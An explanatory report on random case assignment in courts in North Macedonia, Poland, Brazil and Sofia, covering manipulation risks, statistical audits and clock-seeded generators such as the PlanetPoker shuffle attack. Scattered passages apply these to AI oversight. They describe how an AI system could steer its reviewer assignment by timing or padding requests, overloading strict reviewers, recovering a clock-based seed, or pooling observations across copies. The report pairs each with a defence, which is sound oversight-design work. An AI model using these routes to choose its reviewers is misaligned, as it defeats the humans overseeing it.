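More recent allegations concern prosecutors. The Higher Public Prosecutor's Office in Skopje assigned cases in rotation rather than at random. Daniela Lape, who registered and assigned cases there, says that in the summer of 2024 the head of the office, Mustafa Hajrullahi, told her to give a case about a bank to the prosecutor Jovan Cvetanovski. Staff had to wait two or three days for Cvetanovski's turn. In *Engineered Justice*, an investigation for the Investigative Reporting Lab, Lape told Jovanovska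 about similar instructions in two other cases.

If the account is true, the final record would have shown each case going to the next prosecutor in line, as the rules required. The only clue might have been a delay between a file's arrival and its registration. In a strict rotation of ten people, anyone who knows whose turn it is can work out how many cases must pass before a chosen name comes up. Waiting doesn't help in an independent random draw with equal odds, because the chosen person's chance is one in ten each time.

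An AI system that can see a rotation of reviewers could influence which reviewer it gets without a clerk's help, by delaying its own request or submitting harmless ones to move the rotation along.

According to Jovanovska, an internal oversight report confirmed irregularities in how the office had allocated cases. Prosecutors in another town indicted Hajrullahi and Cvetanovski for abuse of office in August 2025, but the court there had not yet decided whether to confirm the charges when the article appeared. Hajrullahi denies wrongdoing, blames a dispute with the country's chief prosecutor, and told a court that at least one prosecutor had instructed the employees to damage Hajrullahi's reputation.

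### Clerks as instruments and witnesses

A court president who wants to choose the judge for a case usually needs a clerk to enter the judge's name or hold back the file. A telephone order may leave no written record, but the clerk who carries it out can testify about it, so whoever gave the order has a reason to keep the clerk quiet.

Accusations against Ivan Dzolev, a later president of the criminal court, also involve clerks. Republika, relying on another news site that cited court insiders, reported that three employees had been under pressure to tamper with ACCMIS. One allegedly asked for a transfer to avoid criminal liability, and another was allegedly moved to a different job soon after writing a note listing violations. The alleged methods included refusing to enter cases and leaving blank slots in the system. This second-hand report from a partisan outlet is much weaker evidence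 than the 2017 inspection. The problem it describes is plausible, though, since clerks under such pressure risk prosecution if they obey and their jobs if they refuse.

The employees at the prosecutor's office say they faced retaliation for speaking out. Five of them complained in writing about Hajrullahi in July 2024, and Hajrullahi sued each of them for €10,000 for defamation and insult. The only two who agreed to speak publicly say Hajrullahi threatened them with dismissal, and one also describes anonymous calls at night.

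An AI oversight scheme may use software instead of clerks to register requests and form the pool of reviewers. An administrator could then change an assignment without help, leaving no colleague who could testify about it. Requiring a second person to approve each manual assignment would restore a potential witness. That person would need protection from whoever gives the orders, and a log that nobody can secretly edit would make their testimony easier to check.

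### Later inspections

A justice ministry commission now inspects how courts use ACCMIS. For 2024, it found no manual assignments in the first-instance and appeal courts it inspected, according to the ministry's *Minutes of the Commission for Supervision of AKMIS in Courts Published*. The courts had also issued a reasoned decision each time they removed a judge from the system or put one back, citing absences of more than five days.

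This is a clear improvement on the phone calls of 2017. It doesn't contradict the testimony from the prosecutor's office, because the commission inspected only courts. The commission also found that courts were short of IT specialists and archivists and didn't regularly publish their annual plans and schedules. Without the schedules, outsiders can't easily check whether a court has changed the pool to suit a case.

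Civil society in Moldova has also called on the country's judicial council to investigate how courts distributed cases, and repeated the request in 2015, as the Legal Resources Centre from Moldova reported in *Societatea civilă solicită repetat Consiliului Superior al Magistraturii investigarea modului de distribuire* (2015). The request is evidence of distrust, but it doesn't prove that anyone manipulated an assignment.

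## Poland: a hardware generator and unpublished source code

Polish courts assign judges to cases with a central program that takes its random numbers from a hardware generator, so an attacker shouldn't be able to compute them from a seed. But in an ordinary case the program chooses among no more than four judges. People also decide which judges to exclude, record who is away and set the figures that determine who counts as busy, and these inputs are easier to influence than the generator.

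The justice ministry developed the program, called the System for Random Case Assignment and known by its Polish initials, SLPS, and has run it since January 2018. The ministry has published a description of the algorithm but not the source code. The current description, gov.pl's *Dokumentacja analityczna* (2025), covers version 1.18, which went into use in June 2025.

### From the list of judges to the pool

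SLPS makes its draws in scheduled sessions. It groups the waiting cases by court division and category, then takes the cases in each category in random order. Someone who files several cases at once therefore can't plan which will go first.

For each case, the program lists the division's judges in that category. It leaves out judges who are excluded from the case, already sit on its panel, or are temporarily not receiving new cases. It also leaves out judges whose allocation index, the share of a normal caseload they should receive, is zero.

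Users can remove a judge with a slider labelled "Exclude from the draw", either for all cases or for one category. Judges on leave for more than three working days are normally excluded too, starting on the last working day before the leave. Users can override this by marking a case or a judge as open to draws despite the absence.

The program then sorts the eligible judges by workload, with the lightest first. A judge's workload rises with each new case by an amount called the cost:

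cost = weight × absence coefficient × (1 / allocation index)

The weight is a number assigned to the case. The absence coefficient is 252 / (252 − d), where d is the number of working days the judge has missed, counted over at most a year. The coefficient stays at 4 when d is 189 or more. A case therefore counts for more when it goes to a judge who has been away or has a reduced caseload, and that judge will receive fewer cases afterwards.

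If a judge has missed 42 days and has an allocation index of 0.5, the absence coefficient is 252/210, or 1.2, and a case with a weight of 2 has a cost of 2 × 1.2 × 2 = 4.8. The same case would have a cost of 2 for a judge with a full caseload and no absences.

The pool consists of the least busy half of the eligible judges, rounded up, with a maximum of four. The program puts the pool in random order, generates a number for the case and divides that number by the size of the pool. The case goes to the judge whose position in that order is the remainder plus one. Because the order is random, the small imbalance that remainders can cause doesn't favour any particular judge.

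The program stores the number with the result. The documentation calls it a "seed", but it decides the draw directly.

### Eight judges, four with a chance

Suppose a division has eight eligible judges, A to H, and judge C is the one from the calculation above. The pool is A, B, C and D. If the generator produces 27, dividing it by 4 leaves a remainder of 3, so the judge in fourth position gets the case. If the random order has put C there, the program adds 4.8 to C's workload.

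| Judge | Workload before | Chance in this draw | Workload after | Chance in the next draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 25% | 0 | 25% |
| B | 1 | 25% | 1 | 25% |
| C | 1.5 | 25% | 6.3 | 0% |
| D | 2 | 25% | 2 | 25% |
| E | 3 | 0% | 3 | 25% |
| F | 4 | 0% | 4 | 0% |
| G | 5 | 0% | 5 | 0% |
| H | 6 | 0% | 6 | 0% |

C now has the highest workload in the division, so C leaves the pool and E joins it. The workload of the new case did not affect the draw that selected C, but it changed the pool for the next one. Anyone who knows that C has just received a demanding case can rule C out for a while, and an outsider with good estimates of all the workloads could narrow eight names down to four.

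### Excluding judges who had no chance

Now suppose someone excludes A, B, C and D before the first draw. Only four judges remain eligible, so the pool shrinks to two, E and F. Each has a 50% chance of being drawn, up from zero.

Excluding E, F, G and H cuts the pool to two, even though none of them could have received the case. A and B now have a 50% chance each, while C and D drop to zero. An auditor who checks only whether the excluded reviewers would have been in the pool will miss this. The auditor has to recalculate the pool as it would have been without the exclusions.

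| Eligible judges | Pool | Chance of each judge in the pool | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | 2 | 50% | 1 bit |
| 5 or 6 | 3 | 33% | 1.6 bits |
| 7 or more | 4 | 25% | 2 bits |

A better generator can't raise these figures. Even if it produces 256 perfectly unpredictable bits, someone who knows the four judges in the pool will guess the chosen judge correctly a quarter of the time. An equal draw among all eight judges would have 3 bits of entropy.

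An attacker who controlled the generator's output could choose any of the four judges in the pool, but not the fifth, who was outside it. Someone who controls exclusions, absences and workloads can bring any judge into the pool, or leave only one eligible. Leaving only one eligible would be conspicuous, but two or three exclusions with plausible reasons might not be.

Some special rules make the odds less even. If a judge is building up a new caseload, a user can switch on an option that gives that judge extra places in the pool. A judge who is first or second on the workload list then takes three of the four places and has a 75% chance of being selected, which lowers the min-entropy to about 0.4 bits. A judge who is third takes two places and has a 50% chance.

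When only two judges are eligible, taking half the list would leave one judge and no random choice. The program instead enters the first judge on the list at least twice, and up to eight times if that judge has a much higher allocation index than the other. This appears to give the first judge a 67% to 89% chance of being drawn. The program also accepts one-off workload adjustments, so someone may be able to move a judge up or down the list, as users of Bulgaria's LawChoice could by changing case counts.

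By inference, an AI system could exploit an oversight scheme that favours the least busy reviewers, much as it could exploit a rotation. It could submit harmless but time-consuming requests until the strict reviewers had heavy workloads. Giving busy reviewers a lower chance of selection, instead of none, would make this less effective.

### What an outsider can check

Before SLPS, Polish courts generally assigned cases in order of arrival. In trials for crimes punishable by 25 years or life in prison, the prosecutor or the defence could ask for a draw and had the right to watch it, as Sieć Obywatelska's *Mysterious random judge allocation algorithm* explains. They have no comparable way to watch a draw made on the ministry's computer.

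The published description lets outsiders study the rules and find the special cases. An outsider who had a full record of one draw, including the eligible judges, their workloads, the order of the pool and the stored number, could repeat the arithmetic and catch a judge's name that didn't match the number. This check wouldn't show that the workloads and exclusions were correct, or that the stored number was the first one the generator produced.

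Jan Żankowski, an engineer, raised similar concerns after reviewing an earlier version of the description for the Moje Państwo Foundation, a Polish transparency group. In the foundation's *Algorithm of the System of Random Allocation of Cases finally disclosed!* (2021), he argues that people can fully trust SLPS only if its inputs are open too and its random numbers come from a public source, such as lottery results. Otherwise, someone could repeat a draw or secretly change the code that runs on the ministry's computer.

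Żankowski also asked who controls the exclusion slider and under what rules. According to the 2025 description, the slider is on the screen for managing a division's judges, but the description doesn't specify who may use it or what reasons they must give.

Żankowski did find the description clear enough for a programmer to write software that follows it, but that software might behave differently from SLPS because the description is ambiguous in places. To choose lay judges, for example, the program sorts them from the most court sessions to the fewest, then takes consecutive names to form a group with the fewest sessions. It isn't clear which end of the list it takes them from. The source code would settle this, and a list of actual draws might too.

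### The lawsuits over the algorithm and the code

Two organisations went to court for different kinds of information. Sieć Obywatelska, which campaigns for open government, asked for the source code. The ministry refused, arguing that the code would let a programmer learn the system's structure and copy or modify it.

The Provincial Administrative Court in Warsaw sided with the ministry on 11 December 2018. It held that source code is a technical tool, contains no message about public matters and has copyright protection. It also thought that disclosure could help outsiders interfere with draws and so threaten judicial independence. It believed that specialist bodies such as the Supreme Audit Office, not the public, should supervise the software. Sieć Obywatelska replied that publishing the code wasn't dangerous and was necessary for public control. The group planned to appeal, but the outcome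 is unclear.

Moje Państwo Foundation asked for the algorithm instead. It lost in the same court in 2018 but won in the Supreme Administrative Court in 2021, after four years of proceedings. The court ruled that the steps leading to the choice of a particular judge are public information, even if a computer carries them out. The ministry then published 46 pages of text and diagrams.

Mazur points out in *Random Case Allocation System Algorithm as Public Information* that the ruling didn't decide whether the source code was public information or how the ministry should release the algorithm. The foundation was also suing for a report of every draw made so far, which would have allowed statistical tests of past assignments. That case was still pending in September 2021.

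The Warsaw court's security argument has some merit. Attackers can search published code for bugs, and even the description of the algorithm helps them by revealing that the pool has at most four judges. But they can't use the code to predict the next output of a working hardware generator, and NIST publishes the algorithms for its generators in full.

Secrecy also does little against insiders. The developers and administrators already have the code, and keeping it from everyone else makes their changes harder to notice. The same would apply in AI oversight if the AI system had written or maintained the assignment software, since secrecy would keep the code from outside auditors but not from the system under review.

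Even if the code were published, the parties to a case would still need evidence that the ministry's computer ran the published version and that the draw used the right inputs.

According to Mazur, the Supreme Audit Office concluded that the project had not achieved its aim of random and even assignment by the end of the audit. But an occasional audit of the whole system can't show a litigant whether a particular draw was fair. *Wyznaczanie składów orzekających w sprawach karnych w sądach powszechnych* (Buwelski, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Warsaw, recommends both independent audits and a practical way for the parties and the public to verify assignments.

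Without such checks, suspicions are hard to confirm or dismiss. The Moje Państwo Foundation mentions media reports that SLPS repeatedly assigned politically sensitive cases about the same person to the same judge. Some repeats will happen by chance. If eight judges are equally likely to receive each of two cases, the same judge will receive both one time in eight.

### Rowicz: a random draw after a judge loses a case

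The central issue in *Rowicz* (a fictitious name), case C-159/25 at the Court of Justice of the European Union, was that even a random draw can follow an improper decision. The dispute began with two appeals over late commercial payments, according to CADE's *Court of Justice of the EU faces landmark question*. The college of the regional court in Warsaw, an administrative body, released a judge from cases already assigned to that judge, and SLPS then drew a replacement.

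In its *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Sąd Okręgowy w Warszawie* (2025), published on EUR-Lex, the regional court asked whether a bench formed in this way was an independent and impartial tribunal established by law. It described the release as arbitrary and contrary to Polish law. It also objected that a government minister had developed SLPS and set its rules, that nobody could examine the source code or assess how vulnerable the program was to manipulation, and that SLPS failed to give judges even workloads.

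EU Law Radar's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz* argues that a random draw can disguise an irregular removal, because the final result looks like chance. Suppose the case goes to the one strict judge in a pool of four. An official who can withdraw cases without giving reasons can take it away and order a new draw. The official can't choose the replacement but has ensured it won't be the strict judge.

On 19 March 2026, Advocate General Spielmann gave the court a non-binding opinion to advise it before it rules. Spielmann proposed that EU law should allow a number generator to assign cases randomly without human involvement, if safeguards prevent arbitrary use and undue interference. But it should not allow a body such as the college to withdraw cases from a judge, even with the judge's consent, under legislation that sets no criteria and requires no reasons.

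The opinion did not require a separate appeal for the judge concerned, provided that the court hearing the dispute could review the assignment. It also did not directly answer the question about secret source code. In EU Law Radar's reading, the opinion treats that question as part of the wider one of whether the safeguards are adequate.

The court gave judgment on 15 October 2026. According to Rzeczpospolita's *System Losowego Przydziału Spraw nie jest idealny* (2026), it held that the new bench counted as an independent and impartial tribunal established by law, even if the judge concerned could not challenge the reassignment. The court also indicated that SLPS should operate under transparent rules that exclude arbitrary use and interference by unauthorised people.

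The ruling concerned a judge whom the college had released at the judge's own request, so it may not protect a reassignment that a judge opposes. Transparent rules also don't necessarily include published source code. The regional court had cited the EU's AI Act, and CADE calls SLPS "AI-driven", but the documented algorithm consists of fixed rules and random numbers.

The advocate general's distinction suggests that an AI oversight scheme should remove an assigned reviewer only on listed grounds, and record the reason before drawing another.

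### Two of the three judges

For cases with a three-judge panel, SLPS draws only the reporting judge, as Bulgaria's central system did. According to gov.pl's description of version 1.18, the other two judges come from a trio that the reporting judge already belongs to. If that judge belongs to several trios, the program picks the one with the fewest cases. If no trio is available, the head of the division names the other two judges. Whoever forms the trios therefore influences two of the three votes, though usually without knowing which cases each trio will receive.

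On 30 September 2025 Justice Minister Waldemar Żurek signed an ordinance letting court officials choose the other two judges. Brussels Signal's *Polish Government ends random selection of judges for court cases* reports that its stated purpose was to make the courts more effective. SLPS would still draw the reporting judge, so that headline is overstated. According to 300Polityka's *Żurek* (2025), Żurek said that the head of the division would choose the other two under a clear procedure.

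Żurek defended the change by attacking SLPS, which judges had nicknamed "ziobrolotek" after a lottery and Zbigniew Ziobro, a former justice minister. He cited unnamed IT specialists in claiming that one person at the ministry could decide which judge received which case. This is possible in principle because the program runs on the ministry's own computers, but Żurek was defending his new policy and isn't a neutral source. If the claim is true, the ordinance didn't fix the problem for the assignment of the reporting judge.

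Critics feared that the government would control the majority on each panel. The minister appoints the heads of courts, and Żurek had replaced 25 of them two weeks before signing the ordinance. The Association of Polish Judges, which Brussels Signal describes as allied with the previous government, predicted that rulings would no longer surprise the government. Ziobro accused the new government of depriving Poles of random assignment.

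The critics are right that two judges can outvote the one chosen at random, though they have partisan reasons to object. The risk depends largely on when the official chooses the other two. A published rota fixed before the case arrives leaves little room for favouritism, but an official who knows the case and the reporting judge can choose colleagues likely to give the desired ruling. Similarly, on a three-member panel of human approvers or supervisors of AI reviewers, one random member would offer little protection if someone could pick the other two after seeing the request.

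It is unclear whether the ordinance was still in force in late 2026. That June, Buwelski was still calling for legislation to clarify how courts should form panels of several judges.

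## Brazil and Sofia: testing past assignments for randomness

A list of past assignments, like the one the Moje Państwo Foundation sought in Poland, lets outsiders check whether some judges received more cases than chance would explain. Statisticians have done this for Brazil's Supreme Court, and the investigative website Bivol did it on a much smaller scale in Sofia. Such a test can expose a strong, repeated bias, but it can't identify the cause or rule out that someone rigged a particular draw or predicted its result.

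### Brazil's Supreme Court

For most cases, the court's software picks one of the 11 justices as rapporteur. The rapporteur can sometimes decide the case alone, and otherwise takes it to a panel of five or to the full court. Public interest in the draw grew in early 2017, when the rapporteur for the Car Wash corruption cases died in a plane crash and the court had to draw a replacement. The court said only that its closed-source software chose at random, taking into account workloads, past assignments and links between cases.

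Marcondes, Peixoto and Stern (2019), in *Assessing randomness in case assignment*, analysed 628,819 cases that the court assigned between February 2008 and July 2017. The court's data showed how many cases of each type went to each seat every day. The researchers counted by seat rather than by justice because a new justice inherits the predecessor's cases. They modelled the 14 most common of the 35 case types.

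If the court shared cases equally, each seat would receive 1/11 of them, or 9.1%. The actual shares ranged from 7.3% to 13.4%. This doesn't prove bias, because the court's president takes no part in the draw and a seat can stay empty for months after a justice leaves. The researchers therefore used a model that allows for absences:

P(seat j) = v_j · e^(a_j + b_j·s_j) / Σ v_i · e^(a_i + b_i·s_i)

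The sum covers all 11 seats. v_j is 1 if seat j can receive cases that day and 0 if it can't, and s_j is the share of that type of case the seat has received since 2001. The researchers estimated a_j and b_j from the data, with a separate a_j for each type of case. If the software treated all seats alike, two available seats with the same history would have the same chance of receiving a case.

The researchers then compared the seats as if all 11 were available and had equal histories. For 13 of the 14 types, they rejected the hypothesis that every seat had the same chance. Most of the differences were too small to matter in practice, but there were enough cases to detect even tiny deviations. In the largest type, with 229,036 appeals, chance alone would typically move a seat's share by only about 0.06 percentage points, so even a harmless difference of half a point would be statistically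 significant.

Some types showed larger differences, which two gaps in the data could explain. The data didn't include the justices' workloads at the time of each draw, and didn't separate random assignments from cases that went straight to a justice already handling a related one. Belisário (2018) analyzed 589,455 assignments for the news outlet Agência Pública and put these direct assignments at about 8% of the total. They could produce a visible surplus if they were concentrated on a few justices.

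Marcondes and colleagues believed that direct challenges to the constitutionality of laws, one of the unevenly assigned case types, were generally unrelated to cases already at the court. Related cases are therefore a weaker explanation for the unevenness in this type. Workload differences might still explain it, so the researchers did not conclude that the draw itself was biased.

They also concluded that nobody can establish from past results alone whether a draw was fair, and that a court has to build the means of checking into the system from the start. They recommended statistically sound, secure and open-source software that outsiders can fully audit and that runs on several kinds of computer. They warned that secrecy leaves a system exposed to its own developers and operators.

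### What the court has changed since

The court had ignored or refused requests for the source code, but in May 2018 it invited outside experts to evaluate the system, according to *Process distribution algorithms* (2018) by IRIS, a Brazilian institute that studies the internet and society. A team from the University of Brasília published its opinion that September. The team favoured releasing the code, and recommended better documentation and assignment data that any scientist or citizen could test.

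In an interview for IRIS's *Inside the Brazilian Supreme Court’s distribution of processes* (2018), team member Henrique Araújo Costa said there was "nothing wrong" with the draw. The team's own report was more cautious. According to *Sistema de sorteio justo, rastreável e auditável para aplicações legais* (Abeni and Lins, 2020), it said that the work hadn't gone far enough to attest to the system's reliability. The court's commission opposed releasing the code and claimed that the team had chosen not to get effective access to it. Costa said that the team had viewed the code in a secure room and seen enough to support its opinion. It is unclear whether the court has since published the code.

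The court moved from drawing cases in groups to drawing them one at a time. Costa argued that individual draws need stronger safeguards, because an attacker could in theory control a single draw but not the result for one case in a batch. For an AI oversight scheme, this suggests collecting requests for a few minutes and drawing reviewers for all of them together, if the work can wait.

In September 2026 the draw assigned Justice Alexandre de Moraes a case involving his wife. He stepped aside and the case went back for reassignment among the other justices, according to Raphaela Peixoto (2026, *Saiba como é feito sorteio no STF que define o relator*). Excluding him before the draw would have avoided a second draw.

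The following month the court's president, Edson Fachin, tightened the rules for requests filed within existing cases, after Justice Kassio Nunes Marques asked him to. Such a request could go directly to the justice handling the case, so someone who wanted that justice could avoid the draw by claiming a connection. Under the new rule, a request from someone who isn't a party to the case needs the presidency's approval before it reaches a rapporteur, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Fachin atende a pedido de Kassio e cria regra para evitar escolha* (2026). *Fachin cria regra para evitar direcionamento de petições a ministros do STF* (Alcântara, 2026) reports that court staff must also formally validate the assignment.

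The rule is meant to check that the connection is real, according to Imirante's *STF cria novas regras para evitar que pedidos sejam direcionados a ministro* (2026). It makes it harder for an outsider to choose a justice, but it gives the presidency more influence over who receives a request. If the court published each decision with its reasons, researchers could separate these assignments from random ones, which the 2019 study couldn't do.

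### The Sofia lay judge

Bivol investigated Sofia City Court, where the two disputed insolvency cases had also arisen. One lay judge, a member of the public who sits alongside professional judges, had served in 24 of 27 cases handled by a deputy president of the court. Bivol put the odds of this happening by chance at less than one in 10^50 and called the result "indisputable mathematical proof" of manipulation.

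The figure appears to come from the binomial formula, which gives the chance of exactly k successes in n independent attempts:

P(k) = C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of n, and p is the chance of success each time. There are 2,925 ways to choose 24 cases out of 27. If 250 lay judges are equally likely to receive each case, the formula gives:

2,925 × (1/250)^24 × (249/250)^3 ≈ 1 / (1.229295 × 10^54)

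The leading digits match Bivol's, so Bivol probably assumed a pool of 250, with equal chances and a fresh draw for every case.

The real pool may have been smaller. Under the *Judiciary System Act*, courts select at random within their colleges or divisions, so the criminal division may not have drawn from every lay judge at the court. The table shows how pool size affects the result.

| Eligible lay judges | Chance that a particular one serves in at least 24 of 27 cases |
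|---|---|
| 250 | 1 in 1.2 × 10^54 |
| 50 | 1 in 2 × 10^37 |
| 10 | 1 in 5 × 10^20 |
| 5 | 1 in 39 trillion |
| 3 | 1 in 307 million |
| 2 | 1 in 41,000 |

Each case may also have needed more than one lay judge. With two places per case and five eligible people, the chance rises to about 1 in 5 million. Bivol presumably noticed this lay judge because the total was so high, and somebody in the pool is more likely to reach such a total than one person named in advance. With 250 lay judges, it is at most 250 times more likely, which makes little difference when the chance is this small.

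A small pool therefore changes the odds enormously but still leaves 24 out of 27 very unlikely. A duty roster would be a better explanation. Suppose the court picked one lay judge at random to serve for a month, and 24 of the 27 cases arrived in that month. The court would then have made one random choice instead of 24, and whichever judge it picked would have received all 24 cases. The same pattern could also arise if a judge works with a fixed panel, or if nearly all the other lay judges are unavailable.

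The calculation is strong evidence against equal, independent draws for each case, but it doesn't show whether the court used a roster, followed a convenient habit or deliberately picked someone. Bivol says an inspection by the Supreme Judicial Council confirmed that the court hadn't allocated lay judges randomly. The inspection is better evidence of what happened because inspectors could examine the court's procedures. Even if the court broke the rules, that doesn't prove anyone wanted to influence a verdict.

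### How many draws a test needs

The bias in Sofia, if it was one, was extreme. A more careful insider might only double a reviewer's chance of being assigned a case. Suppose a scheme has 20 reviewers, who should each receive 5% of the cases, and an auditor suspects one of them of receiving 10%. The auditor picks a threshold that the reviewer's case count would reach less than 5% of the time in a fair draw, then counts the reviewer's cases.

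| Draws | Expected at 5% | Expected at 10% | Threshold | False alarm | Chance of detecting the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5 | 5 | 6 | 4% | 38% |
| 100 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 3% | 55% |
| 200 | 10 | 20 | 16 | 4% | 86% |

The auditor would probably miss the bias after 50 draws but has a good chance of finding it after about 200, provided the auditor chose which reviewer to test before looking at the data. An auditor who checks all 20 reviewers has 20 chances of a false alarm, so needs a stricter threshold. With 400 draws and a threshold of 34 cases, the chance of wrongly flagging anyone is about 4%, and the chance of catching the favoured reviewer is again about 86%.

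Smaller biases take far longer to find. An auditor would need roughly 3,100 draws to have an 80% chance of detecting that a named reviewer receives 6% of assignments instead of 5%. A busy AI oversight scheme might reach that number in days, while a small court might take years.

These figures assume independent draws with fixed chances. Workload balancing breaks that assumption, because each assignment changes the odds of the next. Balancing also makes equal totals poor evidence of honest assignment, as with the built-in test in Bulgaria's LawChoice.

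### One important case among thousands

Now suppose that an insider steers a single case. In 10,000 honest draws among 20 reviewers, each reviewer would receive 500 cases on average, with a standard deviation of about 22, so one extra case would be far too small a change to notice. The steered assignment wouldn't look strange by itself either, since an honest draw would have picked the same reviewer 5% of the time.

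An auditor can do better by testing important cases separately, as long as the list is fixed before anyone looks at who received them. In an honest draw, a particular reviewer has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting at least four out of ten such cases. The chance that any of the 20 reviewers gets that many is about 1 in 50, so such a result justifies an investigation but doesn't prove tampering. The test doesn't work with only one important case because there are no others to compare it with.

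Another approach is to compare the kinds of cases that different judges receive. *Judicial Favoritism of Politicians* (2020), a study of small claims courts in São Paulo, considers testing whether a feature such as the age of the politician in a case varies by judge, which it should not do systematically if assignment is random. But the courts had an average of only 1.74 judges each, with about ten cases per judge, too few for the standard test to be reliable. The study used another method and found support for random assignment. The equivalent in AI oversight would be to compare the size of payments or the sensitivity of software changes across reviewers.

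### A predictable draw can pass

Even a perfectly balanced list may be predictable. In a fixed rotation of 20 reviewers, each receives exactly 100 of the first 2,000 cases. Testing the totals would not reveal the repetition, but testing the order of assignments would.

A good pseudorandom generator leaves no such pattern. Suppose the software hashes a secret seed together with the case number, using SHA-256, and uses the hash to pick a reviewer. The assignments should pass every standard test of randomness, because the tests use only the assignments themselves. But someone who knows the seed, or recovers a weak one from past assignments, can work out the reviewer for any future case.

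A draw can also be partly predictable to someone who doesn't know the seed. In an earlier version of the Brazilian study, Marcondes, Peixoto and Stern (2018) found evidence that a seat's past share of cases affected its chances of being assigned the next one. This fits the court's account of how it balances workloads. As in Poland, the balancing makes the next name easier to guess.

Belisário gives the example of Fachin, who joined the court in 2015, taking a seat that had been empty for almost a year. He received an average of 41 cases a day in the last quarter, against 30 for the justice in second place, probably to compensate for the cases the seat had missed. In 2017 the press reported that court staff expected Fachin to get the Car Wash cases, and the draw did pick him. This illustrates how a draw can use chance and still favour a justice whom insiders can anticipate, though one correct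 guess isn't evidence of tampering.

Presumably, an AI system that knew the seed could time its requests without making the list of assignments look any less random. To rule this out, an auditor would have to find out where the seed came from and who could read it.

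## Online poker and the NIST curve seeds: generators started from the clock

Programmers have often seeded pseudorandom generators from the computer's clock because it is always available and gives a different value each time, but an attacker can also know the time. In 1999 researchers used this weakness to see the hidden cards in online poker. In 2026 an AI model used it to discover how someone had generated a set of well-known cryptographic values almost 30 years earlier. Neither case involved reviewers, so the conclusions below about reviewer draws are inferences.

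### How researchers predicted the cards

PlanetPoker, an early online card room, ran Texas Hold'em games for real money on software from ASF. It published the shuffling algorithm on its website to show that the games were fair. Arkin, Hill and colleagues (1999), at the security firm Reliable Software Technologies, read the algorithm and found that they could predict the shuffles.

A deck of 52 cards has about 2^226 possible orders. The software reseeded its generator before every shuffle with a 32-bit seed, so it could produce at most 4.3 billion of those orders. The seed came from the number of milliseconds since midnight, which limited it to 86.4 million values. By synchronising their program with the server's clock, the researchers cut the likely seeds to about 200,000, or 200 seconds' worth.

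After the first round of betting, a player can see five cards: two in hand and three face up on the table. The program tried the likely seeds until one produced a shuffle with those five cards in the right positions. That shuffle also revealed the other players' hands and the cards still to come.

There are about 312 million ways to deal five cards when order matters, so a wrong seed had roughly a 1 in 312 million chance of matching all five. The researchers' PC could test about 2 million seeds a minute.

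| What the attacker knows | Possible seeds | Time to try them all in 1999 | Wrong seeds expected to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seed has 32 bits | 4.3 billion | 36 hours | 14 |
| It is the time of day in milliseconds | 86.4 million | 43 minutes | 0.3 |
| The server's clock, to within a 200-second window | 200,000 | 6 seconds | 0.0006 |

One correct seed revealed the server's clock time to within a few seconds, which let the program identify later shuffles in less than a second. McGraw (1999) reported in a public notice, *Internet Gambling Exploit*, that ASF had corrected the flaw and that the attack no longer worked. The researchers don't describe anyone else using the attack.

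The case partly supports the Warsaw court's worry that published code helps attackers, since the researchers started from a published algorithm. But publication also led to the repair. Arkin and colleagues recommended publishing good algorithms for scrutiny, because a shuffle's security shouldn't depend on hiding how it works.

The algorithm had another flaw: it swapped each card with one from anywhere in the deck, including positions it had already processed. The same flaw could bias a scheme that shuffles a list of reviewers and takes the first name. With three names, there are 27 equally likely sequences of swaps and six possible orders. Since 27 isn't divisible by six, the orders can't all be equally likely. The second name on the original list comes first in 10 of the 27 sequences, and the third name in 8. Choosing each swap only from the current position onwards removes the bias.

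### Recovering the seed of a reviewer draw

Suppose an AI oversight scheme seeds its generator once a day with the number of milliseconds since midnight, then uses each output in turn to pick one of 20 equally likely reviewers. An attacker knows the algorithm and the numbered list of reviewers, but not when the generator started. There are 86.4 million possible seeds, or about 26 bits of entropy.

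Each assignment the attacker sees reveals about 4.3 bits, because only about one wrong seed in 20 would have produced the same name.

| Consecutive assignments seen | Wrong seeds that still fit, on average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 86.4 million |
| 1 | 4.3 million |
| 2 | 216,000 |
| 3 | 10,800 |
| 4 | 540 |
| 5 | 27 |
| 6 | 1.4 |
| 7 | 0.07 |

Seven assignments are therefore usually enough to identify the seed. A modern laptop could do the search in seconds, and the attacker could then compute every remaining assignment that day. An AI system could use these to time its requests, much as it could if reviewers were assigned in rotation.

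If the attacker knows to the second when the generator started, only 1,000 seeds are possible, and three or four assignments are usually enough to identify the right one. A status page that shows when the server last restarted might reveal the start time.

The search is harder if the attacker sees only some of the assignments. If zero to ten unseen draws could precede each observed one, the attacker also has to work out the size of each gap. That uses up about 3.5 of the 4.3 bits from each observation, so identifying the seed might take about 30 observations instead of seven. Consecutive case numbers would reveal the gaps, and copies of an AI system could fill in many of them by sharing their assignments.

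A scheme could instead reseed from the clock before every draw, as the poker software did. An attacker would see only one name from each draw, compared with five cards from each poker shuffle, and one name isn't enough to identify the seed. The attacker could still try to time a request so that the draw happens at a chosen millisecond. Network delays would make this difficult from far away, but an AI system running in the same data centre might time its request accurately enough to improve its odds. An assignment log that recorded each draw to the millisecond would help the system measure the delay.

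### Where the NIST curve seeds came from

ECDSA, a widely used standard for digital signatures, relies on elliptic curves. NIST published a set of these curves in 2000. To make it hard to hand-pick a curve, the designers hashed an arbitrary 160-bit value and used the result to set some of the curve's constants. The standard calls the 160-bit values seeds and prints them in full, so they were never secret.

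The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, had supplied the curve seeds without saying where they came from. This caused suspicion because someone who knew of a rare kind of weak curve could have tried many seeds and kept one that produced such a curve (Owen, 2026, *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*).

According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best available story about the seeds was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had hashed a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Nobody could find the right sentence. In 2023, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty of $12,288 for the answer, or three times as much if the winners gave it to a non-profit (Robinson, *A Good Day for Cryptography*, 2026).

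In October 2026, an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of the company's Claude model without mentioning the joke. The model solved it in under 30 minutes, according to *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026).

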